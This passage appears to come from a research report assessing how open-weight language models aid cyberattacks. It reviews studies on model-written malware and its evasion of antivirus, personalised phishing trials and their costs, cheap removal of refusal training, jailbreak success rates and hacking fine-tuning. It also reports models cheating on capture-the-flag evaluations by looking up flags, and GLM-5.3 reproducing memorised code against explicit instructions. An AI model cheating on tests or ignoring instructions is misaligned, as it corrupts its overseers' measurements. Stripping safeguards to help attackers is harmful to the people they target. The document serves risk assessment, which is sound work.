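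Much smaller models also produce programs that run. *MalGEN* (2025) tested eight open coding models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, asking each for Windows and Linux versions of 120 multi-stage attack programs. When planning, writing and assembling the program were separate steps, 51 percent of the 1,920 requests produced an executable program, compared with 30 percent when one model had to do the whole job at once. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reached 81 percent. The study recorded the programs' behaviour and found that each did several suspicious things, most often scanning, but it did not show that each program did what its description asked.

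### Did it do what the request asked?

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether malware written by uncensored open models works. The researchers used versions of three open models with their safeguards removed to write harmful tools, which are small add-ons that a user installs and an AI agent then runs. They specified 13 harmful behaviours, such as deleting files, encrypting them or sending them to an outside server. They ran each tool in a controlled environment and counted it as working only if it had the intended effect in every test, usually ten.

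| Safety-stripped model | Average success over 13 behaviours | Success at encrypting files | Success with automatic checks and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 79% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 66% | 75% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 56% | 12% | 100% |

With automatic checks, the models needed an average of 1.1 to 6.8 attempts per tool, depending on the behaviour and the model. Some of the retries were needed because Hu and colleagues also rejected tools too similar to earlier ones. A weak model was therefore nearly as useful as a stronger one, as long as the attacker had a reliable way to test the code. Building that test takes some skill, and the researchers had to write a different one for each behaviour.

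Removing the refusal training made little difference. The original versions of the three models also reached 100 percent, averaging 2.9 attempts instead of 2.5. Four closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, did too, at a cost of one to three cents per tool. This is probably because the tasks are so ordinary. Many legitimate programs delete or encrypt files, and only the purpose makes the code harmful. The tools also get access to the user's files as soon as the user installs them, whereas most malware has to do more, such as survive a restart and receive commands from its operator.

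Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, found that open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters weren't accurate enough at writing PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. They therefore trained four of these models on real malicious scripts and commands, then asked them to generate scripts for 236 examples held out of training. To judge the results, they ran each generated script and the original it was based on, and compared which of 198 detection rules each one triggered.

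Depending on the model, 79 to 93 percent of the generated scripts were valid PowerShell, and 31 to 48 percent triggered exactly the same rules as the original. The best model's match rate fell from 48 to 36 percent when the researchers compressed it to run on modest hardware.

This is good evidence that small models can imitate malware, but the task was easier than it sounds. About half of the test examples were one-line commands, and the rest were scripts of up to roughly 250 lines. The requests described each step the script should take, so anyone writing them would already need to know how the malware worked.

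### Does antivirus software catch it?

VirusTotal flagged none of the 1,300 harmful tools from Hu and colleagues and none of the 1,147 harmless projects they tested, so a clean result was no evidence that a tool was harmless. Combining VirusTotal with five other scanners caught about three quarters of the harmful tools but raised false alarms on more than half of the harmless projects. In *MalGEN*, 46 percent of the programs passed every VirusTotal scanner, and most of the others triggered only a few.

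VirusTotal mostly recognises files that resemble known malware, and newly written code often doesn't, so these results are less alarming than they sound. Security software on a company's machines can also monitor what a program does when it runs. *MalGEN* tested seven simple detectors of this kind, which caught between 63 and 76 percent of the generated programs. The detectors were better at recognising ordinary malware, so the new programs did have some advantage.

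Pianese and colleagues switched off the defences on their test machine, so their results don't show whether the scripts would have escaped detection. But their best scripts were the ones that set off the same public detection rules as real malware, so a defender using those rules would have noticed them.

None of these experiments tested the programs against the full commercial monitoring software that many companies use. AISI's test was more realistic in this respect because its network had antivirus on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes got through that network, but it is unclear from the results how much of the attack depended on malware the model wrote.

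### What attackers already have

An attacker doesn't need a model to get malware. The source code of the Babuk and Conti ransomware leaked in 2021 and 2022. *LLMalMorph* (2025) lists the file-encrypting part of Conti at 8,031 lines and that of Babuk at 3,910, far longer than the scripts that Pianese and colleagues tested. Criminals have used both in real attacks, so they almost certainly work. Their main drawback is that antivirus companies know them well. Their VirusTotal detection rates are 65 percent for Conti and 72 percent for Babuk. A model's code may be cruder, but antivirus companies may also be less familiar with it.

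Simpler malware is also easy to find. Pianese and colleagues collected 830 malicious scripts from public sources, including GitHub, before training their models. Anyone who could repeat their experiment would therefore already have a large supply of malware. The trained models would be useful for adapting it to a new purpose, which the experiment tested only indirectly.

Criminals can also buy finished malware. Lin and colleagues found a worm, a program that spreads by itself, on sale for $399, while the AI services cost at most $199. The worm may still be the better deal, because it is a complete program and the code from an AI service may not compile. Some AI services were probably scams. Lin and colleagues paid for three and never received access, and Forescout later found seven that seemed abandoned, some of which had offered "lifetime access" for up to $300. Someone who downloads an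 open model avoids the risk of paying for a service and losing access to it or never getting it.

A competent programmer could write most of the tools in the experiment by Hu and colleagues quickly, so a model would mainly save time. A beginner could gain more, and novices in the trial by Che and colleagues got further with model-written code than with the internet alone. But none of the studies that ran malware from open models compared it with leaked code, a purchased kit or a human programmer's work on the same task. These studies show that the models can produce working malicious code, but they don't measure how much this adds to what attackers could already get.

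The models they tested were also far weaker than the best open models of late 2026. The largest safety-stripped model whose code Hu and colleagues ran has 30 billion parameters, about 1 percent as many as Kimi K3. A model like GLM-5.3, which can write a working browser exploit, can almost certainly write a program that copies files to a server. Attackers with such models are unlikely to have much trouble getting simple malicious code to run. It is still unknown whether these models can write large, stealthy malware that works better than leaked code.

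At least one group of professional attackers has already used a small open model in its malware. Pianese and colleagues describe LAMEHUG, malware attributed to the Russian state-linked group APT28. It uses a Qwen2.5-Coder model to write commands that gather information about the victim's Windows computer. Small models write short, simple code like this most reliably.

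## Do open models make phishing more effective?

Small models can write phishing emails, just as they can write the short commands in LAMEHUG. The best evidence on whether such emails work comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a field trial at a German university. Employees clicked the link in about 10 percent of the emails that small open models had personalised, compared with 24 percent of those a researcher had personalised by hand. Similar employees clicked the link in about 6 percent of generic emails. Most other trials used closed models, and many phishing studies never measure clicks.

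### Ratings, clicks and passwords

The easiest thing to measure is how convincing a message looks. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 working adults rate emails that GPT-4o had written for them using up to four levels of detail about their jobs. Each extra level raised the rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and made participants more likely to say they would open the link. But they knew every message was simulated phishing, so their answers don't show what they would do with a full inbox on a working day.

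A click is better evidence that a phishing email works, because it shows that the message made someone act. But attackers usually need something more, such as a password, and many people who click never provide it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to employees. Employees clicked on 12.5 percent of the emails but submitted credentials in only 3 percent of the cases where a campaign asked for them.

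Another review called *SoK*, which covers research on AI-written phishing, warns that most studies check only whether the text resembles plausible phishing. Some measure only whether a model complies. *GuardPhish* (2026), for example, tested eight open models with 800 phishing requests and reported success rates for emails of 89 percent with Phi-3 14B and 4 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. Neither figure shows whether the emails would fool anyone. Refusals are also a weaker obstacle to phishing than to malware, because a good phishing email can have exactly the same wording as a legitimate one.

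### Meta's simulated victims

Besides their trial with human attackers, Wan and colleagues tested how well Llama 3 could deceive a simulated person. A language model generated profiles of victims with occupations, interests and cultural backgrounds, and a judge model then played each victim in a conversation. The model being tested had to build rapport and get the victim to do something harmful, such as install malware or reveal a company's security details. Meta used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 to avoid refusals.

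The judge model scored each of the five models on 250 test cases. Four people also rated the models on ten of these cases, without knowing which model was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The judge model scored the open Qwen 2 72B slightly below GPT-4 Turbo and well above the much larger Llama 3 405B. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to add risk beyond that of models already available.

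The judge's scores and the human scores had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a good reason to trust the judge's ranking of the conversations, but weak evidence of how real victims would behave. The human raters read the same simulated conversations, so if the simulated victim was too trusting, the attacker would have looked persuasive to them as well. A simulated victim also answers every message, while a real one may never open the first or may ask a colleague about it. Because a model played all the victims, the test partly measured how well each attacker could persuade that model. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like people. Their method is an inexpensive way to compare models, but it can't measure how often real people would click.

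*SoK* describes experiments in which a language model talked with its targets in real time, and about half of them disclosed sensitive information, including some who had received a clear warning. The email trials below don't test conversation, because each message had to succeed without a follow-up.

### Closed models against human writers

In an early trial with 112 participants, phishing emails written by people drew more clicks than those written by GPT-4. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), recipients clicked on 37 percent of emails from GPT-4, 74 percent of those that people wrote using a set of rules for credible phishing, and 62 percent of those that combined both methods.

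A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people into four groups. A generic email got clicks from 12 percent of its group and an expert's email from 54 percent. Fully automated emails also got 54 percent, and automated emails that a person could correct got 56 percent. The automated system used GPT-4o to research each recipient online and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the message. Heiding and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1, an open model, but sent none of its emails to participants.

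With about 25 people per group, the true difference between the expert and the model could easily be 25 points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the expert wrote one email for the whole group while the model wrote a separate one for each person. The participants, mostly from universities, had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and stated their field of work in advance, so they were probably more receptive than employees would be.

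*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a far larger trial, run as part of a university's regular phishing exercises. The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions for three emails, and sent each of the 9,129 employees one of the six resulting emails. A fake login page recorded who entered data.

| Scenario | Clicked, human email | Clicked, GPT-4 email | Entered data, human email | Entered data, GPT-4 email |
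|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Notice about a coming event | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

GPT-4's advantage was clear only for the event notice. Bethany and colleagues also mark the overall difference in clicks as significant, but its t-value of 1.84 is below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. The pretext mattered far more than the writer, since the supervisor's request got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer. All the emails bypassed the spam filter and seemed to come from inside the university, so the results apply to an attacker who has already taken over a university account or can imitate one convincingly.

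The trial compared only one professional with one model, and the researchers had edited the human emails to match GPT-4's in urgency and personalisation. Still, it is good evidence that a 2023 model could replace a competent writer for a message sent to thousands of people. The result should also hold for any open model that writes about as well as GPT-4 did. The strongest open models of late 2026 probably do, but no one appears to have published a trial that tests their phishing emails on people.

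### Real recipients, open models

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent emails generated by five companies' models to 108 older volunteers in California, and twelve clicked. Meta and DeepSeek publish their models' weights. Emails from Meta's models succeeded in 8 of 91 attempts, and those from DeepSeek's models in none of 40. The closed models together succeeded in 4 of 138. The trial is too small to rank Meta's models against DeepSeek's, because zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate of almost 9 percent, the rate for Meta's models. The emails also used different templates, so a model may have done well because its template happened to offer something the volunteers wanted.

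Czybik and colleagues ran the first large phishing trial using open models on the attacker's own hardware. Their system searched the web for each employee's email address. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, extracted the relevant facts, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 turned them into a profile. Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, then chose a sender and wrote the email. Small models had difficulty producing well-structured emails, so the researchers first trained Phi-4 on made-up examples from GPT-4o, a closed model. They compared the system with a senior researcher who had experience in phishing and was given seven minutes per target.

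| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by open models | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, from an earlier template | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by language models almost triples the click rate. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the personalised emails went only to employees with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to employees without any. Among employees with public information, 32 of 547 (5.9 percent) clicked on a generic email. Compared with that rate, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8, which is still much too large a difference to be due to chance.

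More information about a target didn't help. Employees with short or medium-length profiles clicked on more than 12 percent of the personalised emails, but those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3 percent, barely more than the 5.5 percent for generic emails in the same group. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to stray from the facts when given many, but only slightly, and the lower click rate may instead be because prominent academics are warier of unexpected invitations. Francia and colleagues found that details could backfire if they were wrong, vague or out of place, so a model working from a longer profile also has more chances to make a mistake.

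The university had warned its staff to expect phishing in the coming weeks, which probably lowered all the click rates. The researchers arranged for the spam filter to let their emails through, which could have raised the rates, but when the filter was exposed to the attacks, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. The researchers recorded clicks but not passwords, so the trial doesn't show how many accounts an attacker would have gained.

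Comparing the 10 percent in this trial with the 54 percent in the one by Heiding and colleagues is not a reliable way to measure how much worse open models are. The trials differed in their recruitment and warnings, and *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) reports that dangerous interactions with phishing emails vary greatly between organisations. The gap between the models and the researcher within the trial by Czybik and colleagues is better evidence that small open models write worse phishing emails than a skilled person. In a small side test with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, so a stronger model might narrow that gap.

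### What a click costs

A model can make phishing more profitable without being more persuasive than a person. If an email takes *t* hours of work at an hourly wage *w*, other costs are *c*, and a fraction *p* of recipients click, then

$$\text{cost per click} = \frac{wt+c}{p}$$

Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a target and write an email by hand. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, plus one cent for sending, each email cost $19.59. Their automated system cost four cents per email, plus the same cent for sending. Both kinds of email had a 54 percent click rate, so a click cost about $36 by hand and nine cents with the model. This roughly 390-fold difference comes entirely from the time saved, because the click rates were equal.

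The advantage shrinks if one email works for many people, as the expert's did. Spreading the 34 minutes over 25 recipients cuts the expert's cost per click to about $1.47. Heiding and colleagues overlook this when they estimate profit. They count half an hour of work for every copy of the expert's email and 15 minutes for every copy of the generic one. This makes ordinary mass phishing look unprofitable, which is hard to reconcile with how common it is.

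Building the automated system took an estimated 260 hours, worth $16,120. The system would pay for itself after about 825 recipients if the alternative were writing every email by hand, or after almost 22,000 if it were sending one expert-written email for every 25 people.

The results from Czybik and colleagues allow a similar calculation for open models. Their system took about 45 seconds per email and cost about three cents, including the rental of one graphics processor. The table adds one cent for sending and leaves out the cost of building the system and writing the generic email. The click rate for the generic email is the rate among employees with public information.

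| Type of email | Cost per email | Clicks per 1,000 delivered | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $0.01 | 59 | $0.17 |
| Personalised by open models | $0.04 | 104 | $0.38 |
| Personalised by a researcher | $4.04 | 242 | $16.70 |

An attacker with an unlimited list of addresses would still get the cheapest clicks from a generic email. Personalisation is worth paying for when the number of targets is fixed, as in an attack on a single company. For every 1,000 employees, the open models would bring in 45 more clicks than a generic email for an extra $30, or about 67 cents each. Replacing the models with a person would add another 138 clicks, but each would cost about $29, and the work would take 117 hours. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, the person's average cost per click would be about $2.70, still seven times that of the models.

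This saving would hardly matter in an attack on the freight company, which has sixty employees. A person could write to all of them in seven hours and would probably get more clicks. Small open models are most useful against organisations with thousands of employees, where nobody would write to each employee by hand.

### Templates and phishing kits

Many attackers succeed without personalising their messages. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examined real attacks from hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. Most of the attackers used commonplace messages and didn't search the hijacked mailbox for details to include, yet at least 11 percent of them took over another employee's account. A model could at best improve these attackers' templates, and in the German trial GPT-4o's generic email did no better than the university's old one.

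Criminals can also buy phishing kits, which package a fake login page with the code that collects passwords. The models in these trials wrote only the message, so an attacker could use one with a kit. None of the trials compared the two. The writer of the email seems to matter little once someone has reached the fake page. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, about 44 percent of those who clicked entered data, whether GPT-4 or the professional had written the message.

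Using an open model saves an attacker little money, because closed models cost only a few cents per email. The larger benefit is that no provider sees the targets' names and profiles, which is partly why Czybik and colleagues chose local models.

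## What changes when safety training is removed or hacking skill is trained in?

An attacker who runs an open model privately can also alter it. Removing its refusal training makes it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training it on hacking tasks may improve its hacking ability. Removing refusals has cost researchers at most a few thousand dollars, with no measured loss of ability. The results of hacking training vary much more. OpenAI gained almost nothing from it in 2025, while other groups clearly improved weaker models. In October 2026, Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model still solved 81 percent of the tasks in an exploit-writing test.

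### What refusals block in practice

In many hacking tests, models don't refuse even with their safety training intact. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to write exploits for ten of ExploitBench's flaws. But it refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. The tricks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

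Security researchers also write exploits, and nothing in the ExploitBench tasks suggests a crime, which explains this difference. Anyone who can describe an attack as ordinary security work may therefore get help from the released model without altering it. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards also failed to stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network.

Closed models can refuse far more often than open ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a comparison by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. A model that refuses a tester would probably also refuse many defenders.

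All these tests used the models as their developers released them, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

### The price of removing refusals

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, for less than $200 and found that it kept its general abilities.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so it has more than 50 times as many parameters as the Llama model. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals using about 2,200 hours of graphics processor time, at a cost of roughly $4,400, according to Vonk's summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). The altered model refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90 percent before. Anthropic estimated that a practised team would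 need only about 600 hours, or $1,200.

Most attackers wouldn't have to pay even that, because others posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release. Attackers would still need data-centre hardware to run the model.

Anthropic also tested whether simple techniques could get GLM-5.3 to carry out attacks in a simulated world. Vonk reports results for three techniques, with 50 attempts per variant. The technique that required only a misleading message worked 64 percent of the time, and the two that required control over the model itself worked 92 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues report the same range of success rates and say that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

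The comparison with Claude is therefore weaker than it sounds. Two of the three techniques can't be used through Anthropic's service, so only the misleading message tested both models' resistance to the same attack. The other two results show an advantage of keeping the weights private, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic trained its model better.

### Does a model lose ability along with its refusals?

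Evidence suggests that a model loses little capability when its safety training is removed. Wallace and colleagues' helpful-only version of gpt-oss kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic saw no drop on science questions with GLM-5.3 either. When Hu and colleagues used safety-stripped models to write malware, the models needed slightly fewer attempts than the originals.

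Science questions are a poor test of a model's ability to carry out long attacks, though. A fall in reliability from 99 to 96 percent per step would make an agent far less likely to finish a 32-step attack, but GPQA could easily miss it. CAISI's GPQA score for GLM-5.2 had a standard error of two percentage points, so a real loss of three points could be mistaken for chance variation.

Evaluators could check this by running the original and altered versions of a strong open model on the same cyber range, but no one appears to have published such a comparison. Because the originals seldom refuse in these tests, the comparison would be simple to run, and an attacker with a similar task could use the original and avoid any loss of capability. Removing refusals would matter more for openly malicious requests, where even a slightly damaged model is more useful than one that refuses.

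### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as good at hacking as they could, to estimate what an attacker might achieve with it. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a comparable model from scratch.

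They trained the larger gpt-oss on 264 CTF challenges, mostly from high school and university competitions, in an environment with a command line, hacking tools and web access. They blocked websites that contained solutions. They then tested the model on professional-level challenges held out of training and on five small cyber ranges. They also tried several ways to improve the model's performance without this training.

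| What OpenAI tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals | No meaningful benefit, because the original never refused these tasks |
| Training on 264 challenges | A slight rise on professional challenges, within the margin of error |
| Adding web search | Useful information in about 4% of attempts |
| Training on another model's successful solutions | No improvement |
| Having the model choose among several possible next commands | A minor improvement |
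| Repeating each challenge | An estimated 367 attempts to solve 75% of professional challenges |

Besides the main training, only large numbers of retries added more than four percentage points. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below OpenAI's closed model o3, and neither model completed any of the ranges without hints.

Wallace and colleagues think the training did so little because gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security. It managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent before release, so further training on 264 challenges was unlikely to fix these problems.

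The figure of 367 attempts comes from a formula that allows for repeated failures with the same cause:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* measures how useful further attempts are. The attempts are independent if *α* is 1, and each further attempt adds less if *α* is lower. For example, a model that succeeds on 20 percent of first attempts needs seven attempts to reach a 75 percent chance of success if they are independent, but about 440 if *α* is 0.3.

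Wallace and colleagues' estimate is rough because they extrapolated it beyond the number of attempts they made. They also note that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for someone searching open-source code on a private machine, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### Was it enough to justify the release?

One argument for release was that the specially trained gpt-oss was no better at hacking than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be well below its "High" threshold, the level at which hacking abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The other was Wallace and colleagues' conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could do.

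The second part of the argument has a gap for hacking, because the study compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 only on biology. Its only baseline for hacking was o3. In CAISI's later Cybench test, gpt-oss solved about three times as many challenges as DeepSeek R1. An attacker limited to open models may therefore have gained considerably from gpt-oss, at least on tasks like CTF challenges. This doesn't refute the first part of the argument, since a model can improve a lot and still be below a dangerous level.

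Comparing a new model with those of a single month also dates quickly. By late 2025, GPT-5 led CAISI's Cybench test, so o3 no longer represented the best closed models. gpt-oss therefore looks less important in hindsight, but the estimate of its worst case can also become too low, because people keep developing better agent programs and training material for the same weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used a simple agent program and a fairly small training set with no examples of unknown flaws in real software. They also warn that small increases from successive open releases could add up. A developer could reduce both problems by repeating the worst-case test with newer tools and keeping an absolute limit on what it will release. If a released model exceeded the limit when retested, the developer couldn't recall it, but would know to hold back the next one and warn defenders.

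### What a small budget can buy

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Henderson and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with much less money. They measured how much an open model could improve on a fixed budget of eight hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. That would cost about $16 at the $2 an hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. The model could improve through retries, revised instructions and training on its own successful attempts, but had no help from a stronger model.

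The model's score on InterCode-CTF, a set of fairly easy challenges from picoCTF, rose by more than 40 percent in relative terms (going from 50 to 70 percent, for example, would be a 40 percent increase). Testing a model exactly as released can therefore noticeably underestimate what even an attacker with very little money could do with it.

How much of this gain an attacker would see depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an agent can reset after a failure from those that an attempt permanently changes. CTF challenges and downloaded software can be reset, but a company's live network mostly can't, so an intruder there can't retry as freely.

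More deliberate training raised mid-sized models' scores on CTF challenges in two studies by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025). In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, they trained models on just 486 records of successful attempts. Scores across three sets of challenges rose by up to 11.6 percentage points. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9 percent at the first attempt, about as many as a DeepSeek model roughly 20 times its size. In *Cyber-Zero*, they simulated the training records from published solutions instead of running the challenges. The largest gain was 13.1 points.

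The starting models probably explain much of the gap between these gains and OpenAI's, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent and had less room to improve than the models in the other studies. The 40 percent gain also includes the benefit of retries, which OpenAI measured separately. Training of this kind seems to help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one, but none of these studies produced an open model better than the best closed ones.

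OpenAI's result does not set a general limit on what training can add. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 in the Japanese institute's exploit-writing test. According to noze, Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a huge body of text. For GLM-5.3, post-training included the security practice that Axios reported.

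It is unclear how much of the gain came from the security practice, because Z.ai also improved the model's general coding and described its hacking abilities as "emergent". A criminal group would struggle to repeat training on this scale, but it doesn't have to because Z.ai has published the trained model.

Extra time still helps a model this capable, but with diminishing returns. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's results from a timed test in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit-writing tasks in two hours and 130 in six, an increase of 24 percent. The stronger, closed Mythos 5 gained more from the extra time, rising 36 percent from 181 tasks to 247.

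### Taking hacking material out

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of subject areas. The model's ability to exploit software flaws grew with that training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's training exercises. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with those tasks.

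Moonshot removed both kinds of material from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested whether versions trained with and without the material could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent had the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target with the usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

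| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The new training would have raised Kimi's score by 57 points, and removing the material reduced that gain by only about a sixth. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. It later matched Mythos 5 on AISI's defended ranges.

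Even the drop of 9.5 points is uncertain. All four scores exactly match a 21-task test on which the models solved 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks. A larger test could produce the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance. Moonshot would need about 200 tasks to detect a drop of this size reliably. Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement over Kimi K3 is too large to explain by chance.

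Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing a model with public weights that extended the limit of what AI can do in hacking. It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal also took Kimi from slightly above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which Constantin calls an open model, to slightly below it. The removal may have worked by this standard, but the standard is relative and would permit a more capable release every few months. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review.

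### Would the cut survive further training?

Nobody appears to have tested this. The most encouraging evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the data they used to train small models from scratch. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge using up to 300 million tokens of such text.

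Moonshot's cut is likely to be less durable. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so the released model kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary science writing, and a developer can hardly remove knowledge of how programs use memory from a model that is supposed to write programs.

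OpenAI's experience also shows that removing only some of the training data on a subject may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues then removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had been trained on the full amount, and the two models did about equally well on biology.

Zhuo and colleagues reported gains larger than the 9.5 points that Kimi lost, using fairly small training sets. This suggests that others could restore the missing skill, though not necessarily cheaply. The models Zhuo and colleagues trained were about 1 percent of Kimi's size, and OpenAI's attempt shows that a well-trained model may gain little from additional challenges.

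Moonshot could find out by giving both versions of K3.1 Pro the same additional security training and measuring how quickly the released one caught up. Outsiders have only the released version, so they can't make that comparison, but they could retrain it and see whether its score rises.

Attackers might not need to retrain the model. Moonshot allowed three attempts per task, and an attacker working on a private copy of the target could make many more. If the removal mainly made the model less reliable, retries could make up much of the difference with little extra effort. If it erased knowledge that certain tasks require, an attacker stuck on one of those tasks could try GLM-5.3 instead.

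## How far can the test scores be trusted?

A score like Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81 percent for writing exploits can overstate what an attacker could do with the model, because the model may have recalled the answers, looked them up, relied on hints or faced no defenders. In one audit of 22 models, 37 percent of the solved challenges involved cheating. A score can also be too low if the evaluators used poor tools, a short token limit or few retries. On another test, better tools raised one open model's score by 15 points. Even an accurate score doesn't show how much damage attackers will do.

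### Answers from memory

Developers train language models on huge amounts of open-source code, and evaluators build many of their tests from the same code. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code the model reproduced from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Pogorelec.

If a researcher deletes the line of a program that checks the length of a password, a model that has memorised the original can find the missing line by comparing the two versions. This works only because a correct version exists. When an attacker looks for an unknown flaw in a real program, the published code already contains the flaw, so remembering that code is much less useful. Memorisation might still help if the flaw is recent and the model remembers an older version without it.

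GLM-5.3 would not necessarily have failed 80 percent of those runs without its memory. In some, the recalled code provided an early clue, but in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. The score is probably too high, but it is unclear by how much.

GLM-5.3 broke no rules in that test. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told it not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly reproduced memorised code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, and cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. Evaluators need programs that are private or newer than the model's training data, so that the model can't have seen them.

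### Looking up the answer

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, whose solutions are public. The agents could search the web. The researchers counted it as cheating if an agent searched online for a challenge's solution or flag, or looked for the flag in its own machine or the test's files. Reading documentation or researching a general technique did not count. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked the record of every run, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

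Each model attempted each challenge under three conditions: with no instruction about cheating, with an instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, and with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Told to solve it legitimately | Warned of automatic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
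| Challenges on which models tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Challenges solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The middle column leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped before doing anything. Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and the other, DeepSeek-R1, solved nothing.

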